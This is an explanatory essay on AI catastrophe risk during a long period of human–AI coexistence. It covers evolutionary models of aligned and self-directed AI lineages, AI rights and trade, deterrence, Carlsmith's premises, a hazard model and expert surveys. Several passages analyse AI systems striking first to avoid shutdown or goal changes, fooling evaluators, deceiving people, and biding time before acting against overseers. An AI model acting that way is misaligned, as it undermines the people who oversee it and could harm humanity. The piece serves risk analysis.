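Helping people doesn't automatically help an AI lineage grow. If aligned instances make people richer, and people then build more data centres, self-directed lineages can use those data centres too. They get the benefit without spending resources on helping people, so they outgrow the lineages that helped.

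A failure that hits a whole lineage at once can change this. A lineage's instances share the same learned parameters and often the same infrastructure, so one fault or power shortage could stop them all. Being aligned is a small disadvantage in every normal cycle, but it becomes an advantage after such a failure if people mostly restore the aligned instances.

Without any extra rewards in normal cycles, a lineage's long-run growth rate per cycle is:

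growth = p × ln[A + H(fs + (1 − f)(1 − s))] + (1 − p) × ln[m(1 − cf)]

The first half is growth in a cycle with a failure, and the second half is growth in a normal cycle. Each is weighted by how often that kind of cycle happens. The logarithms are there because growth multiplies from one cycle to the next.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| f | Share of the lineage's instances that are aligned | Varies |
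| p | Chance of a shared failure in each cycle | 0.05 |
| c | Share of its resources that an aligned instance spends on people | 0.10 |
| m | Number of instances that one self-directed instance becomes in a normal cycle | 2 |
| s | Chance that people help an aligned instance after a failure; for a self-directed instance it is 1 − s | 1 |
| H | Number of instances people restore for each one they help | 1 |
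| A | Number of instances the lineage restores by itself for each one it had | 0 |

These values come from one of Lo and Zhao's examples, in which people never make a mistake about whom to help and AI can't restore itself. Putting them into the equation gives the following results.

| Aligned share | 100 instances become, in a normal cycle | 100 instances become, after a failure | Long-run growth per cycle |
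|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 200 | 0 | None, because the first failure ends the lineage |
| 10% | 198 | 10 | 71% |
| 25% | 195 | 25 | 76% |
| 50% | 190 | 50 | 78% |
| 75% | 185 | 75 | 77% |
| 100% | 180 | 100 | 75% |

The fully self-directed lineage grows fastest in 19 cycles out of 20 but has only an 8% chance of lasting 50 cycles. The half-aligned lineage does best in the long run. After 200 cycles, it would typically be about 28 times as large as a fully aligned lineage that started at the same size.

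### How accurate must people be?

As long as people choose better than at random (s above ½), natural selection favours this aligned share:

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + A/H)/(2s − 1)

A result below 0 means no alignment, and a result above 1 means full alignment. The first term, p/c, is the value of the insurance. The rest subtracts the protection that self-directed instances get anyway, because people help them by mistake or the lineage can restore itself.

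Alignment survives only if people's accuracy, s, is above ((1 − p)c + p)/((1 − p)c + 2p), even when AI can't restore itself at all. AI's ability to restore itself divided by people's ability to restore it (A/H) must also be below p/((1 − p)c), even when people are perfectly accurate. The table shows both thresholds when alignment uses 10% of an instance's resources.

| Chance of failure per cycle | Highest aligned share selection can favour | Minimum accuracy | Maximum self-restoration, relative to human restoration |
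|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 92% | 10% |
| 2% | 20% | 86% | 20% |
| 5% | 50% | 74% | 53% |

AI gains less from people's help as failures become rarer. Engineers try to make computer systems reliable, and in this model their success would weaken AI's reason to be useful to anyone else. Rarer failures also raise the required accuracy, which is a problem if overseers already have too much to check.

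People could also reward aligned AI in normal cycles with money or computing power. If the extra reward makes up for the growth an instance loses by being aligned, selection favours full alignment however rare failures are. If being aligned reduces growth by 10% and people identify aligned AI with 90% accuracy, a reward worth 12.5% of an instance's normal growth would be enough. Rewarding AI for good work therefore looks more promising than only rescuing it after disasters, as long as people can tell which work is good.

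### How the incentive can disappear

A lineage can spend resources on self-repair instead of on helping people. If people are 95% accurate and the other values stay as in the example, each unit of resources spent on people yields 9 units of restoration. Selection favours an aligned share of about 45% until self-repair yields more than that, at which point the favoured share drops straight to zero. A small technical improvement could therefore end AI's reason to help people well before AI reached the full self-sufficiency that Cotra and Lee tried to forecast.

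AI can also become less dependent just by growing. Suppose people can restore 1,000 instances after a failure, and AI can restore 10% of its instances by itself. With perfect accuracy and the other example values, selection favours an aligned share of about 40% at 1,000 instances and 31% at 2,000. Above about 5,300 instances, there is so little human help per instance that the favoured share is zero, although neither AI's technology nor people's judgement has changed. If AI can keep growing without human help, alignment then disappears for good. If it can't, failures keep reducing the number of instances, and alignment may return.

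People may also stop checking which AI systems deserve help. Checking takes effort, and everyone benefits from aligned AI whether or not they check. In the original example, more than about 49% of people have to check before selection favours any alignment, even if checkers never make a mistake. When everyone shares the benefits equally, people who check do slightly worse than those who don't, and checking dies out. Checking can survive if checkers keep enough of the benefit for themselves, but only if enough people are checking when AI becomes influential.

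In Lo and Zhao's model, people inherit the habit of checking or not checking, so it spreads or dies out over human generations. A government can instead deal with free riding by taxing everyone to pay inspectors. Free riding is therefore a stronger argument for maintaining public institutions than for expecting coexistence to fail.

Punishing self-directed AI can't simply replace helping aligned AI, because the penalty has to be the right size. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, evaluators misjudge 10% of instances, and any instance they judge self-directed loses part of its growth. Genuine alignment wins only if this penalty is between about 12% and 56%. If the penalty is smaller, self-direction is worth the risk, and if it is larger, fooling the evaluators works better than genuine alignment, because they sometimes punish aligned AI by mistake.

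Alignment that depends on punishment also fades once people can no longer punish. Suppose people stop distinguishing between aligned and self-directed AI, and a fully aligned lineage shrinks by 5% relative to a self-directed one in each AI cycle. If a human generation spans 50 cycles, the aligned lineage falls to about 8% of its original relative size within one generation.

### Some alignment may not be enough

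Selection favours the amount of alignment that is best for AI's growth, and people may need more. Lo and Zhao assume that aligned activity speeds up human population growth, that self-directed activity slows it down, and that both effects get stronger as AI becomes more numerous relative to people. If this influence has no upper limit, people need an aligned share above:

harm / (benefit + harm)

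If a unit of self-directed AI activity harms people half as much as a unit of aligned activity benefits them, people need more than a third of AI activity to be aligned. But when failures happen in 2% of cycles and alignment carries a 10% penalty, selection favours aligning at most 20% of activity. If AI can outgrow people without their help, it keeps providing some useful services while the human population shrinks towards zero. As in gradual disempowerment, this can happen without anyone seizing power.

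Lo and Zhao also tried 400,000 random combinations of values, assuming that AI couldn't restore itself and got no rewards in normal cycles. Selection favoured some alignment in 7.9% of the combinations, but as much as people need in only 2.4%. Adding a reward worth 20% of an instance's normal growth raised that 2.4% to 36.4%. Nobody knows the right ranges for the values, so these percentages aren't probabilities of survival. They do show that whether AI still does some good can be a very different question from whether it does enough.

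### When AI can't survive without people

The most reassuring result is that AI can't drive the human population to zero if AI can't restore itself at all and people's ability to restore it shrinks as their numbers fall. This holds even if selection favours too little alignment. As people become fewer, they restore less AI after each failure, so the AI population falls, its harm fades, and people can recover. Lo and Zhao show one simulation in which this happens and the AI population then grows again.

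This supports part of Butler's conjecture, but it offers people little protection. The result doesn't guarantee that people will be numerous, free or well treated, and it doesn't rule out repeated collapses. In the model, a population can shrink to a fraction of a person and still recover, whereas a real society could fall apart long before that. The result also covers only slow harm from a population that evolves without planning, so an AI system that didn't care about its own survival could still kill everyone at once.

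Once AI can restore itself well enough to outgrow people without their help, the outcome can depend on luck. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations that differed only in when failures happened. In 52% of them, the aligned share rose high enough within ten human generations to secure lasting human growth. Early failures helped because they slowed AI down while the human population was still growing. People flourished in one run with five failures in the first human generation, but declined towards zero in another with only one.

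### How far to trust the model

Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions rather than forecasts. They acknowledge that the values are hard to estimate, and they know of no record of failures that destroy every AI instance except those people restore. They deliberately simplify human society, and they leave out AI systems that understand how people choose whom to help and plan around it.

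The main model assumes that instances of the same lineage act independently, so half can be aligned while the rest are not. This is questionable because copies of one AI model have the same training and may well behave alike. In an appendix, Lo and Zhao work out what happens if all the instances act together, so that a lineage is either fully aligned or fully self-directed. With the example values and perfect accuracy, selection favours full alignment until AI's ability to restore itself reaches about 16% of people's ability to restore it, compared with 53% in the main model. Identical copies would therefore be more helpful while they were very dependent on people, but would stop helping sooner.

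Most of the results also make the doubtful assumption that evolution is fast enough for AI to have already reached the aligned share that selection favours. When Lo and Zhao dropped this assumption in three examples, AI typically took between 12 and 45 human generations, or at least 300 years, to get close to that share. In every case, at least 87% of AI activity was still aligned on average during the first human generation after people lost direct control, even though one population was heading for 20%. Good behaviour over the first few decades would therefore be poor evidence about what comes later. But AI companies can retrain a model far faster than selection acts, so their decisions will probably matter more than selection for as long as they are in charge.

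The model is also vague about who restores AI. After a real failure, the company that owned the system would probably restart it and choose the version that made the most money. Profit is an imperfect guide to whether a system has been good for people in general. For the incentive to work as Lo and Zhao describe, courts, regulators and customers would have to make beneficial behaviour profitable.

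### Would trade keep the peace?

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the legal rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, which companies already have. Their proposal is for AI that is about as capable as people, makes long-term plans and has goals that differ from ours. Under current law, the company that owns such a system can switch it off or change its goals. The system therefore has a reason to strike first, and people have a reason to strike before it does. The table shows illustrative payoffs.

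| | People attack | People leave AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI gets 5,000, people get 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | AI gets 0, people get 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Both sides prefer peace to war, but each does better by attacking, whatever the other does. A contract not to attack wouldn't help, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. Courts could enforce small contracts, though, such as one for an AI system to design a vaccine in return for computing time. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades are worth 5,001, slightly more than a successful surprise attack.

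This works only if both sides expect to keep trading for a long time. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting (valuing future gains less than present ones) and say that including it would generally just require more trades. But if the relationship has a 0.1% chance of ending after each trade, the expected value of trading for as long as possible is only 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000. No number of trades would then make peace worth more than a successful attack. The figures are invented, but an AI system that expects its developer to replace it within months would face this problem. Even when trade is worth more, each side should still attack if it is sure the other is about to attack.

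Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade reduces conflict between people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had long traded with each other have had less religious violence. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who were given Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But in these cases neither side could copy itself or learn to do all of the other side's work.

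People would also need something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that AI could gain from hiring people even if it were better at every job. An AI system short of chips might pay people to look after its servers so that it could use its chips for more valuable work. The argument fails if AI is short of energy, because people need energy too. Salib and Goldstein accept that AI would then have a strong incentive to take the world's power supply and let people starve. Restrepo's model also challenges the argument, because in it AI eventually works on every task that limits growth.

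In an online discussion of *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a reader asked whether AI systems with property rights would soon own everything. The reply was that this depends on whether people can keep an advantage in producing some goods. This means that giving AI systems these rights protects people best while people are still economically useful, when they need the protection least.

Giving AI rights could even make a later conflict worse. An AI system that is strong enough to be dangerous but not to win could use its earnings to become much stronger, and then attack. To try to prevent this, Salib and Goldstein would make the rights conditional on AI not building up the ability to harm people, and would give it no right to privacy, to improve itself or to reproduce. They think rights would lower the risk overall, because in their model conflict is almost certain without them. Someone who thinks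 peace is likely anyway has less reason to accept the risk of granting them.

### Bringing AI into existing institutions

*Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett, 2024) draws on an earlier version of Salib and Goldstein's argument and proposes gradually bringing AI systems into the legal system. Barnett gives the example of an AI that only wants paperclips. If it can't own anything, it has a reason to deceive people. If it can earn money and buy paperclips legally, it has a reason to avoid crime, because getting caught would stop it from getting more paperclips. Barnett would combine these freedoms with technical controls on AI.

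Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that this is like stopping burglary by handing burglars the money. He argued that wherever the law draws the line, some AI systems will gain by secretly crossing it. An AI system that can own property may get more paperclips if it also starts a pandemic, since AI doesn't get sick. He added that if AI systems don't care about people, they could all gain by agreeing to kill people and share their property. Barnett answered that people with very different aims mostly live together peacefully, and that wars usually happen because bargaining fails. Byrnes thinks this peace relies heavily on people's strong desire to fit in, which AI may not share.

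Institutions would also have to adapt quickly. If AI systems came to own 95% of all capital within a few years but had no say in government, politicians would be tempted to confiscate it, and the AI systems would have a reason to stop them. Giving AI a say in proportion to its wealth or numbers would mean abandoning one person, one vote. Salib and Goldstein point out that foreign companies can't vote either, and governments rarely tax them so heavily that their property rights become worthless, but foreign companies own a far smaller share of capital than the AI systems would.

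### Making AI need people on purpose

People could also try to keep AI permanently dependent on them, perhaps by keeping control of a vital component or of a restart step that no machine could perform. Lo and Zhao's result for AI that can't restore itself is the best formal argument for this.

A harsher version would threaten to destroy resources that AI needs. Salib and Goldstein mention the possibility of a "dead hand" system that would do this if AI took over. The name comes from a Soviet system for launching nuclear weapons even if the country's leaders were dead. Suppose an AI system has a 90% chance of winning a war that destroys 20% of the world's resources. It can expect to end up with 72% of the original total (0.9 × 0.8). If the dead hand raises the destruction to 80%, it can expect only 18%, which makes a peaceful deal much more attractive. But people rely on many of the same power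 stations and factories, so a false alarm could itself be a catastrophe. A capable AI system would also have a strong reason to disable the dead hand before attacking.

Even the milder version would be hard to maintain, because an AI company would save money by removing the human step from its own systems. And if only a few people could perform that step, Cotra's worry about a small group of defectors or captives would apply to them.

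## How do risk estimates change if the mixed period is long?

If people remain necessary to AI's work for decades, the risk of catastrophe over the next thirty years is probably lower than if AI replaces them quickly. The total risk could still be higher, because people would be exposed to the dangers of the mixed period for longer. The total depends on whether those dangers shrink over time and on how safe the world would be once AI could do without people.

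### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) splits one argument for catastrophe into six premises and assigns each a probability, assuming that any earlier premises are true. The premises concern AI systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy, and that can plan and understand how power would help them.

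| Premise, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| 4. Some systems in use do seek power, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
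| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning it destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

Multiplying these gives about 5%, but the total ranged from about 1% to about 40% when Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises. Carlsmith raised the estimate to more than 10% in May 2022, and the structure of the argument is now more useful than the number.

None of Carlsmith's premises requires AI to have replaced human institutions. A long mixed period would matter most for the fifth premise, because people who still ran the courts, armies and power companies would have more ways to stop a disaster from becoming permanent. Carlsmith points out that $1 trillion in damage, the cost of about six Hurricane Katrinas, is very far from the end of human control. If coexistence halved the probability of the fifth premise from 40% to 20%, the total risk would halve to 2.6%.

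Nobody has shown that halving is the right adjustment. Carlsmith's 40% estimate already allows for the chance that the world will respond effectively after a trillion-dollar disaster, especially if AI improves slowly, so a large discount for coexistence could count the same reason for hope twice.

The other probabilities would also change. Carlsmith notes that a later deadline would raise the estimate. If the deadline moved to 2120, the chance that such systems become affordable rose to 90%, and the chance of a trillion-dollar failure rose to 85%, the total would be 4.7% even with the fifth probability halved, which is close to the original estimate.

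Carlsmith also briefly considers a worse kind of coexistence, in which people share power with misaligned AI systems that they can't remove, but doubts it would be stable for long. A system with long-term goals could behave well for years after its release, wait for a crisis to weaken its overseers, and then act. Every extra year would give it another opportunity, so the risk is easier to represent as a probability per year than as a single probability by 2070.

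### A model of the mixed period

The following model is an illustration, and its risk inputs are invented. In it, the mixed period can end in two ways. A catastrophe can happen while people and AI are still running things together, or AI can replace people, which may itself bring a catastrophe. The model has three inputs:

- m is the hazard rate of catastrophe during the mixed period, meaning the chance per year given that the period hasn't ended yet.
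- λ is the hazard rate of replacement.
- q is the chance that replacement brings a catastrophe when it comes.

If all three stay constant, the risk of catastrophe by year T is:

risk = (m + λq)/(m + λ) × (1 − e^(−(m + λ)T))

The second part is the chance that the mixed period has ended by year T, whether well or badly. The first part is the chance that it ended in catastrophe.

Suppose m is 0.2% a year and q is 10%. λ is 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by a forecast's median number of years until replacement. A ten-year median gives a λ of 6.9% a year, and a fifty-year median gives 1.4%.

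| Risk of catastrophe | Ten-year median | Fifty-year median |
|---|---|---|
| By year 10 | 6.4% | 3.1% |
| By year 30 | 11.0% | 8.1% |
| By year 50 | 12.2% | 11.7% |
| By year 100 | 12.5% | 17.0% |
| Eventually | 12.5% | 21.3% |
| *Eventual risk from the mixed period* | *2.8%* | *12.6%* |
| *Eventual risk from replacement* | *9.7%* | *8.7%* |

Slow replacement is safer for about the first 54 years, because it postpones the 10% risk that comes with replacement. After that, it is more dangerous. At year 30, there is still a 62% chance that the slow world is in its mixed period, so most of its risk is still to come.

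Delay lowers the risk from replacement itself only from 9.7% to 8.7%. But the mixed period lasts much longer, so the risk it contributes more than quadruples. Even if replacement became perfectly safe in the slow world (q = 0), the eventual risk there would be 12.6%, slightly more than the fast world's 12.5%. With q still at 10%, the slow world would match the fast world only if m fell to 0.04% a year, one fifth of its original value, because replacement takes five times as long.

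### Does the danger end once AI has replaced people?

The model optimistically assumes that people who survive replacement are safe for good, which is why delay looks so harmful. Some people do expect lasting safety, because they think well-aligned superintelligence could prevent later catastrophes. But rival AI systems might still go to war, or a system's goals might slowly change.

Suppose instead that the world after a successful replacement is as dangerous as the mixed period, at 0.2% a year. The risk by year 100 is then 26.3% with a ten-year median and 24.3% with a fifty-year median. Slow replacement is now safer at every date, because prolonging the mixed period no longer adds danger that faster replacement would avoid.

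Whether a long mixed period is desirable therefore depends on what follows it. If replacement would bring lasting safety, each year of waiting does harm by delaying that safety. But if similar risks would continue after replacement, a longer mixed period only postpones them.

### Choosing a date for replacement

The ten-year and fifty-year medians roughly match the forecasts by Cotra and Lee for self-sufficient AI. Those forecasts are only a stand-in for λ, because AI might take over most institutions before it is self-sufficient, or people might keep running them long afterwards.

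A constant rate also fits Lee's forecast poorly over the first 20 years. It implies a 24% chance of replacement in that time, while Lee puts the chance of self-sufficiency by then at less than 10%. This mismatch has little effect on the risk estimates. If replacement is impossible for the first 20 years and then happens at a constant rate that keeps the median at 50 years, the risk by year 30 falls from 8.1% to 7.6%, and the eventual risk falls from 21.3% to 20.4%.

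Lee's view that self-sufficient AI might never arrive is harder to accommodate. If the mixed period never ends and m stays constant, catastrophe is certain to happen eventually, however small m is. Anyone who takes Lee's view seriously therefore has reason to distrust the "eventually" row, since nobody can know that a yearly risk would stay the same for a thousand years.

Expert surveys give a date in between. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that artificial general intelligence would arrive before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050. The definition covers only non-physical work, so 2050 is an early date for full replacement. With a median of 24 years, from 2026 to 2050, the model gives a risk of 9.6% by year 30 and 15.8% eventually.

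The results are also sensitive to m, and some researchers think the danger is much greater than 0.2% a year. In September 2026, an Anthropic safety researcher put the chance that AI could kill all humans within ten years at more than 10%, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. That month, Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

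A 10% chance over ten years is about 1% a year. If m were that high, slow replacement would be riskier even by year 30, with a risk of 24.4% compared with 19.4%. But warnings like these may be largely about AI that improves very fast. If so, much of the 10% should be counted in λ and q, and setting m to 1% would overstate the yearly risk of a slow mixed period.

### What could make the mixed period safer, or more dangerous?

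The inputs would probably change over a long mixed period. This table shows the risk in the fifty-year case if m or q is different from the start. For comparison, the unchanged ten-year case has a risk of 11.0% by year 30 and 12.5% eventually.

| Change to the fifty-year case | By year 30 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.1% | 21.3% |
| Half the yearly danger (m = 0.1%) | 5.8% | 16.1% |
| Half the danger of replacement (q = 5%) | 6.4% | 17.0% |
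| Half of both | 4.1% | 11.4% |
| Twice the yearly danger (m = 0.4%) | 12.5% | 30.2% |
| Twice the danger of replacement (q = 20%) | 11.4% | 30.1% |

Of these changes, only halving both dangers makes slow replacement safer than fast replacement in the long run. Doubling either danger makes slow replacement riskier even within 30 years.

The most obvious reason to expect m to fall is that governments and companies learn, and they may well get serious warnings before anything worse happens. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. Some forecasters expected such events to lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of the world's population.

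Steady learning could change the result by making permanent coexistence the safest of the three cases. Suppose m starts at 0.2% but halves every 20 years. The eventual risk with a fifty-year median is then 13.6%, only about one percentage point above the fast case. If replacement never came, the eventual risk would be just 5.6%, because the yearly risk would shrink fast enough for the total to level off.

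More time could also reduce q. Researchers could improve alignment, and Carlsmith remarks that 50 years is a long time to make progress on it. Courts could settle who is liable when an AI system causes harm, and legislatures could repair agencies that had come to approve whatever the software recommended. None of this happens just because time passes. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies warned that the world may need more time for security measures and oversight, but lacks the tools to slow AI development deliberately. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools.

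The same statement describes one of the main forces in the other direction, competitive pressure that stops any company or country from slowing down alone. As AI gets cheaper, more groups can also run dangerous systems, and Carlsmith expects the less responsible ones to accept risks that others then feel forced to match. Terrorists and criminals would have more years to misuse AI. If each actor has a small, independent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, ten times as many actors make m almost ten times as large.

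Fading skills could raise both m and q, since overseers who miss more mistakes would also be less able to judge whether AI was ready to take over completely. Better engineering also has a downside in Lo and Zhao's model, where rarer failures give AI less reason to be useful to people. So m could fall for 20 years as companies fixed obvious faults, then rise as people forgot how to manage without AI.

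### Catastrophes that people recover from

So far, every catastrophe has counted the same, whether or not people could recover from it. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki separate a catastrophe from the permanent outcomes that might follow, which are extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment. If p is the chance of a catastrophe and Q is the chance of avoiding all of these outcomes once it has begun, then:

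existential risk through a catastrophe = p × (1 − Q)

A 20% chance of catastrophe with a Q of 90% carries an existential risk of 2%, which is lower than the 2.5% risk from a 5% chance of catastrophe with a Q of 50%.

Working human institutions may raise Q. If an AI-designed disease killed a tenth of the population while people still ran the farms, hospitals and power grids, the survivors would know how to keep them going. If AI systems had run everything for a generation and then turned hostile or stopped working, the survivors might not know how to run them. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that recovery doesn't have to restore the old institutions, as long as people can still build a civilisation with a future.

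This weakens the case against a long mixed period. Suppose people recover from 80% of catastrophes that happen during the mixed period, but only 20% of those that come with replacement. Both figures are invented. With these figures, the original model gives the following results.

| | Ten-year median | Fifty-year median |
|---|---|---|
| Eventual risk of any catastrophe | 12.5% | 21.3% |
| Eventual existential risk | 8.3% | 9.5% |
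| Existential risk by year 30 | 7.4% | 3.6% |

The slow world still has far more catastrophes, but its eventual existential risk is only 1.2 percentage points higher. Someone who cares mainly about extinction could accept that increase in order to halve the risk over the next 30 years. Someone who also cares about the millions who would die in recoverable catastrophes could reasonably disagree.

However, high values of p may well occur together with low values of Q. Sienicki and Sienicki note that prevention and recovery may depend on the same institutions and infrastructure, so a government too weak to prevent a disaster may also be unable to rebuild after one. A society that recovered might also build the same kind of AI and face the risk again.

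The formula also covers only risks that involve a catastrophe. Gradual disempowerment can happen without one, so anyone estimating the total risk has to add it separately. A mixed period with good hospitals and reliable power might not reduce that risk at all.

### Fast and slow progress in a survey of experts

The two 2026 surveys above polled a panel of AI experts, superforecasters (generalists with strong forecasting records), and members of the public. Between 19 May and 10 June, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a catastrophe in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. Panel members answered for a slow-progress scenario, in which AI is only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030, and a rapid-progress scenario, in which it can match or surpass the best people at cognitive and physical tasks by then.

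| Median expert's forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These forecasts support the idea that delay lowers near-term risk. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. The median expert also gave a roughly 25% chance that, if progress were rapid, two more of the world's eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040. Such a shift would make institutions harder to repair later.

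Between 2050 and 2100, the forecast risk rises by one percentage point with slow progress and by five with rapid progress, so the slow forecast doesn't catch up with the rapid one as it does in the original model. If the danger ended once very capable AI had arrived safely, the rapid forecast should barely rise after 2050. The experts apparently expect the world to stay dangerous after AI can do most work, which is closer to the version of the model in which delay always helps.

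But the slow scenario describes AI in 2030, and progress could speed up in 2031, so it isn't a forecast for a mixed period that lasts all century. The question also leaves out any loss of control in which people stay alive. Nobody asked what would happen after 2100, when, in the original model, a long mixed period would cause most of the damage.

### Sceptics who expect the danger later

An earlier project, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), did cover the very long run. It brought together 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks in 2023, the groups read background material, debated and made forecasts. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the typical worried participant 31.

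The first question concerned only existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse that lasts at least a million years. A later, broader question also covered other bad outcomes, including AI halving the human population or lowering people's average rating of their own lives below 4 out of 10.

| Median forecast | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% |
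| Any of the wider set before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Any of the wider set, 2100–2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Any of the wider set, 2200–3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Any of the wider set within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

The last row isn't the sum of the three above it, because each figure is a separate median.

The worried group's and the sceptics' forecasts are much closer over a thousand years, partly because of the longer horizon and partly because the question covers milder outcomes. On the narrow question, the worried group's forecast was about 170 times the sceptics'. Widening the set of outcomes while keeping the same deadline reduced the ratio to about five, and extending the deadline reduced it to 1.3. The wider set of outcomes therefore explains most of the fall in the ratio, but the gap in percentage points narrowed only when the deadline was extended.

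Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. But when Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the worried group's median was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450, with three sceptics answering "never".

The sceptics therefore predicted a mixed period lasting centuries. Their reasons resemble those of Lee and of Narayanan and Kapoor, though they also thought that companies or governments might choose not to use powerful AI widely. They expected much of the harm to come later, as in the model's fifty-year case. Spread evenly, their forecasts imply an annual risk of just over 0.1% until 2200 and about 0.03% after that, so the sceptics seem to expect the danger to fade eventually.

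Nobody can check a forecast for the year 3023. Staff at the project's funder and others in the effective altruism community, where concern about AI is common, also recommended the worried participants. The figures are mainly useful for showing that someone can worry little about AI this century and still worry about it over the longer term.

The participants also disagreed about whether faster change would raise the risk. Rosenberg and colleagues asked how their forecasts would change if the world economy grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070. Ten participants thought existential catastrophe would then be more likely, and four saw no effect. The other eight thought it would be less likely, partly because such growth would suggest that people had learned to control very powerful AI.

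### Do estimates rise when the deadline is removed?

In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, risk estimates were barely higher without a deadline than with one. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5% for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at any time. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports a mean of 14.4% for extinction within 100 years. If forecasters expected a long and dangerous mixed period, their estimates should rise noticeably when there is no deadline.

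This could mean that researchers place nearly all the risk in the next century, or that they give much the same number whatever the deadline. The two questions were also worded differently. Estimates vary far more with who answers than with the deadline. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a mean estimate of 50.5% among the audience before a Harvard event, though people who attend a talk on AI risk are not a random sample.

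Discussion doesn't bring the estimates together either. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists and superforecasters spent four months sharing their best arguments in the forecasting tournament that preceded the Rosenberg project, and neither group persuaded the other much.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to analyze the arguments that guests on Lex Fridman's podcast made about AI. Podcast guests don't represent the whole field, but the method shows where their arguments differ. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, agree about the current state of the technology and about how bad extinction would be. They disagree about how fast AI's abilities will grow and whether people could recover from its failures, so in the terms used above, they disagree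 about λ and Q.
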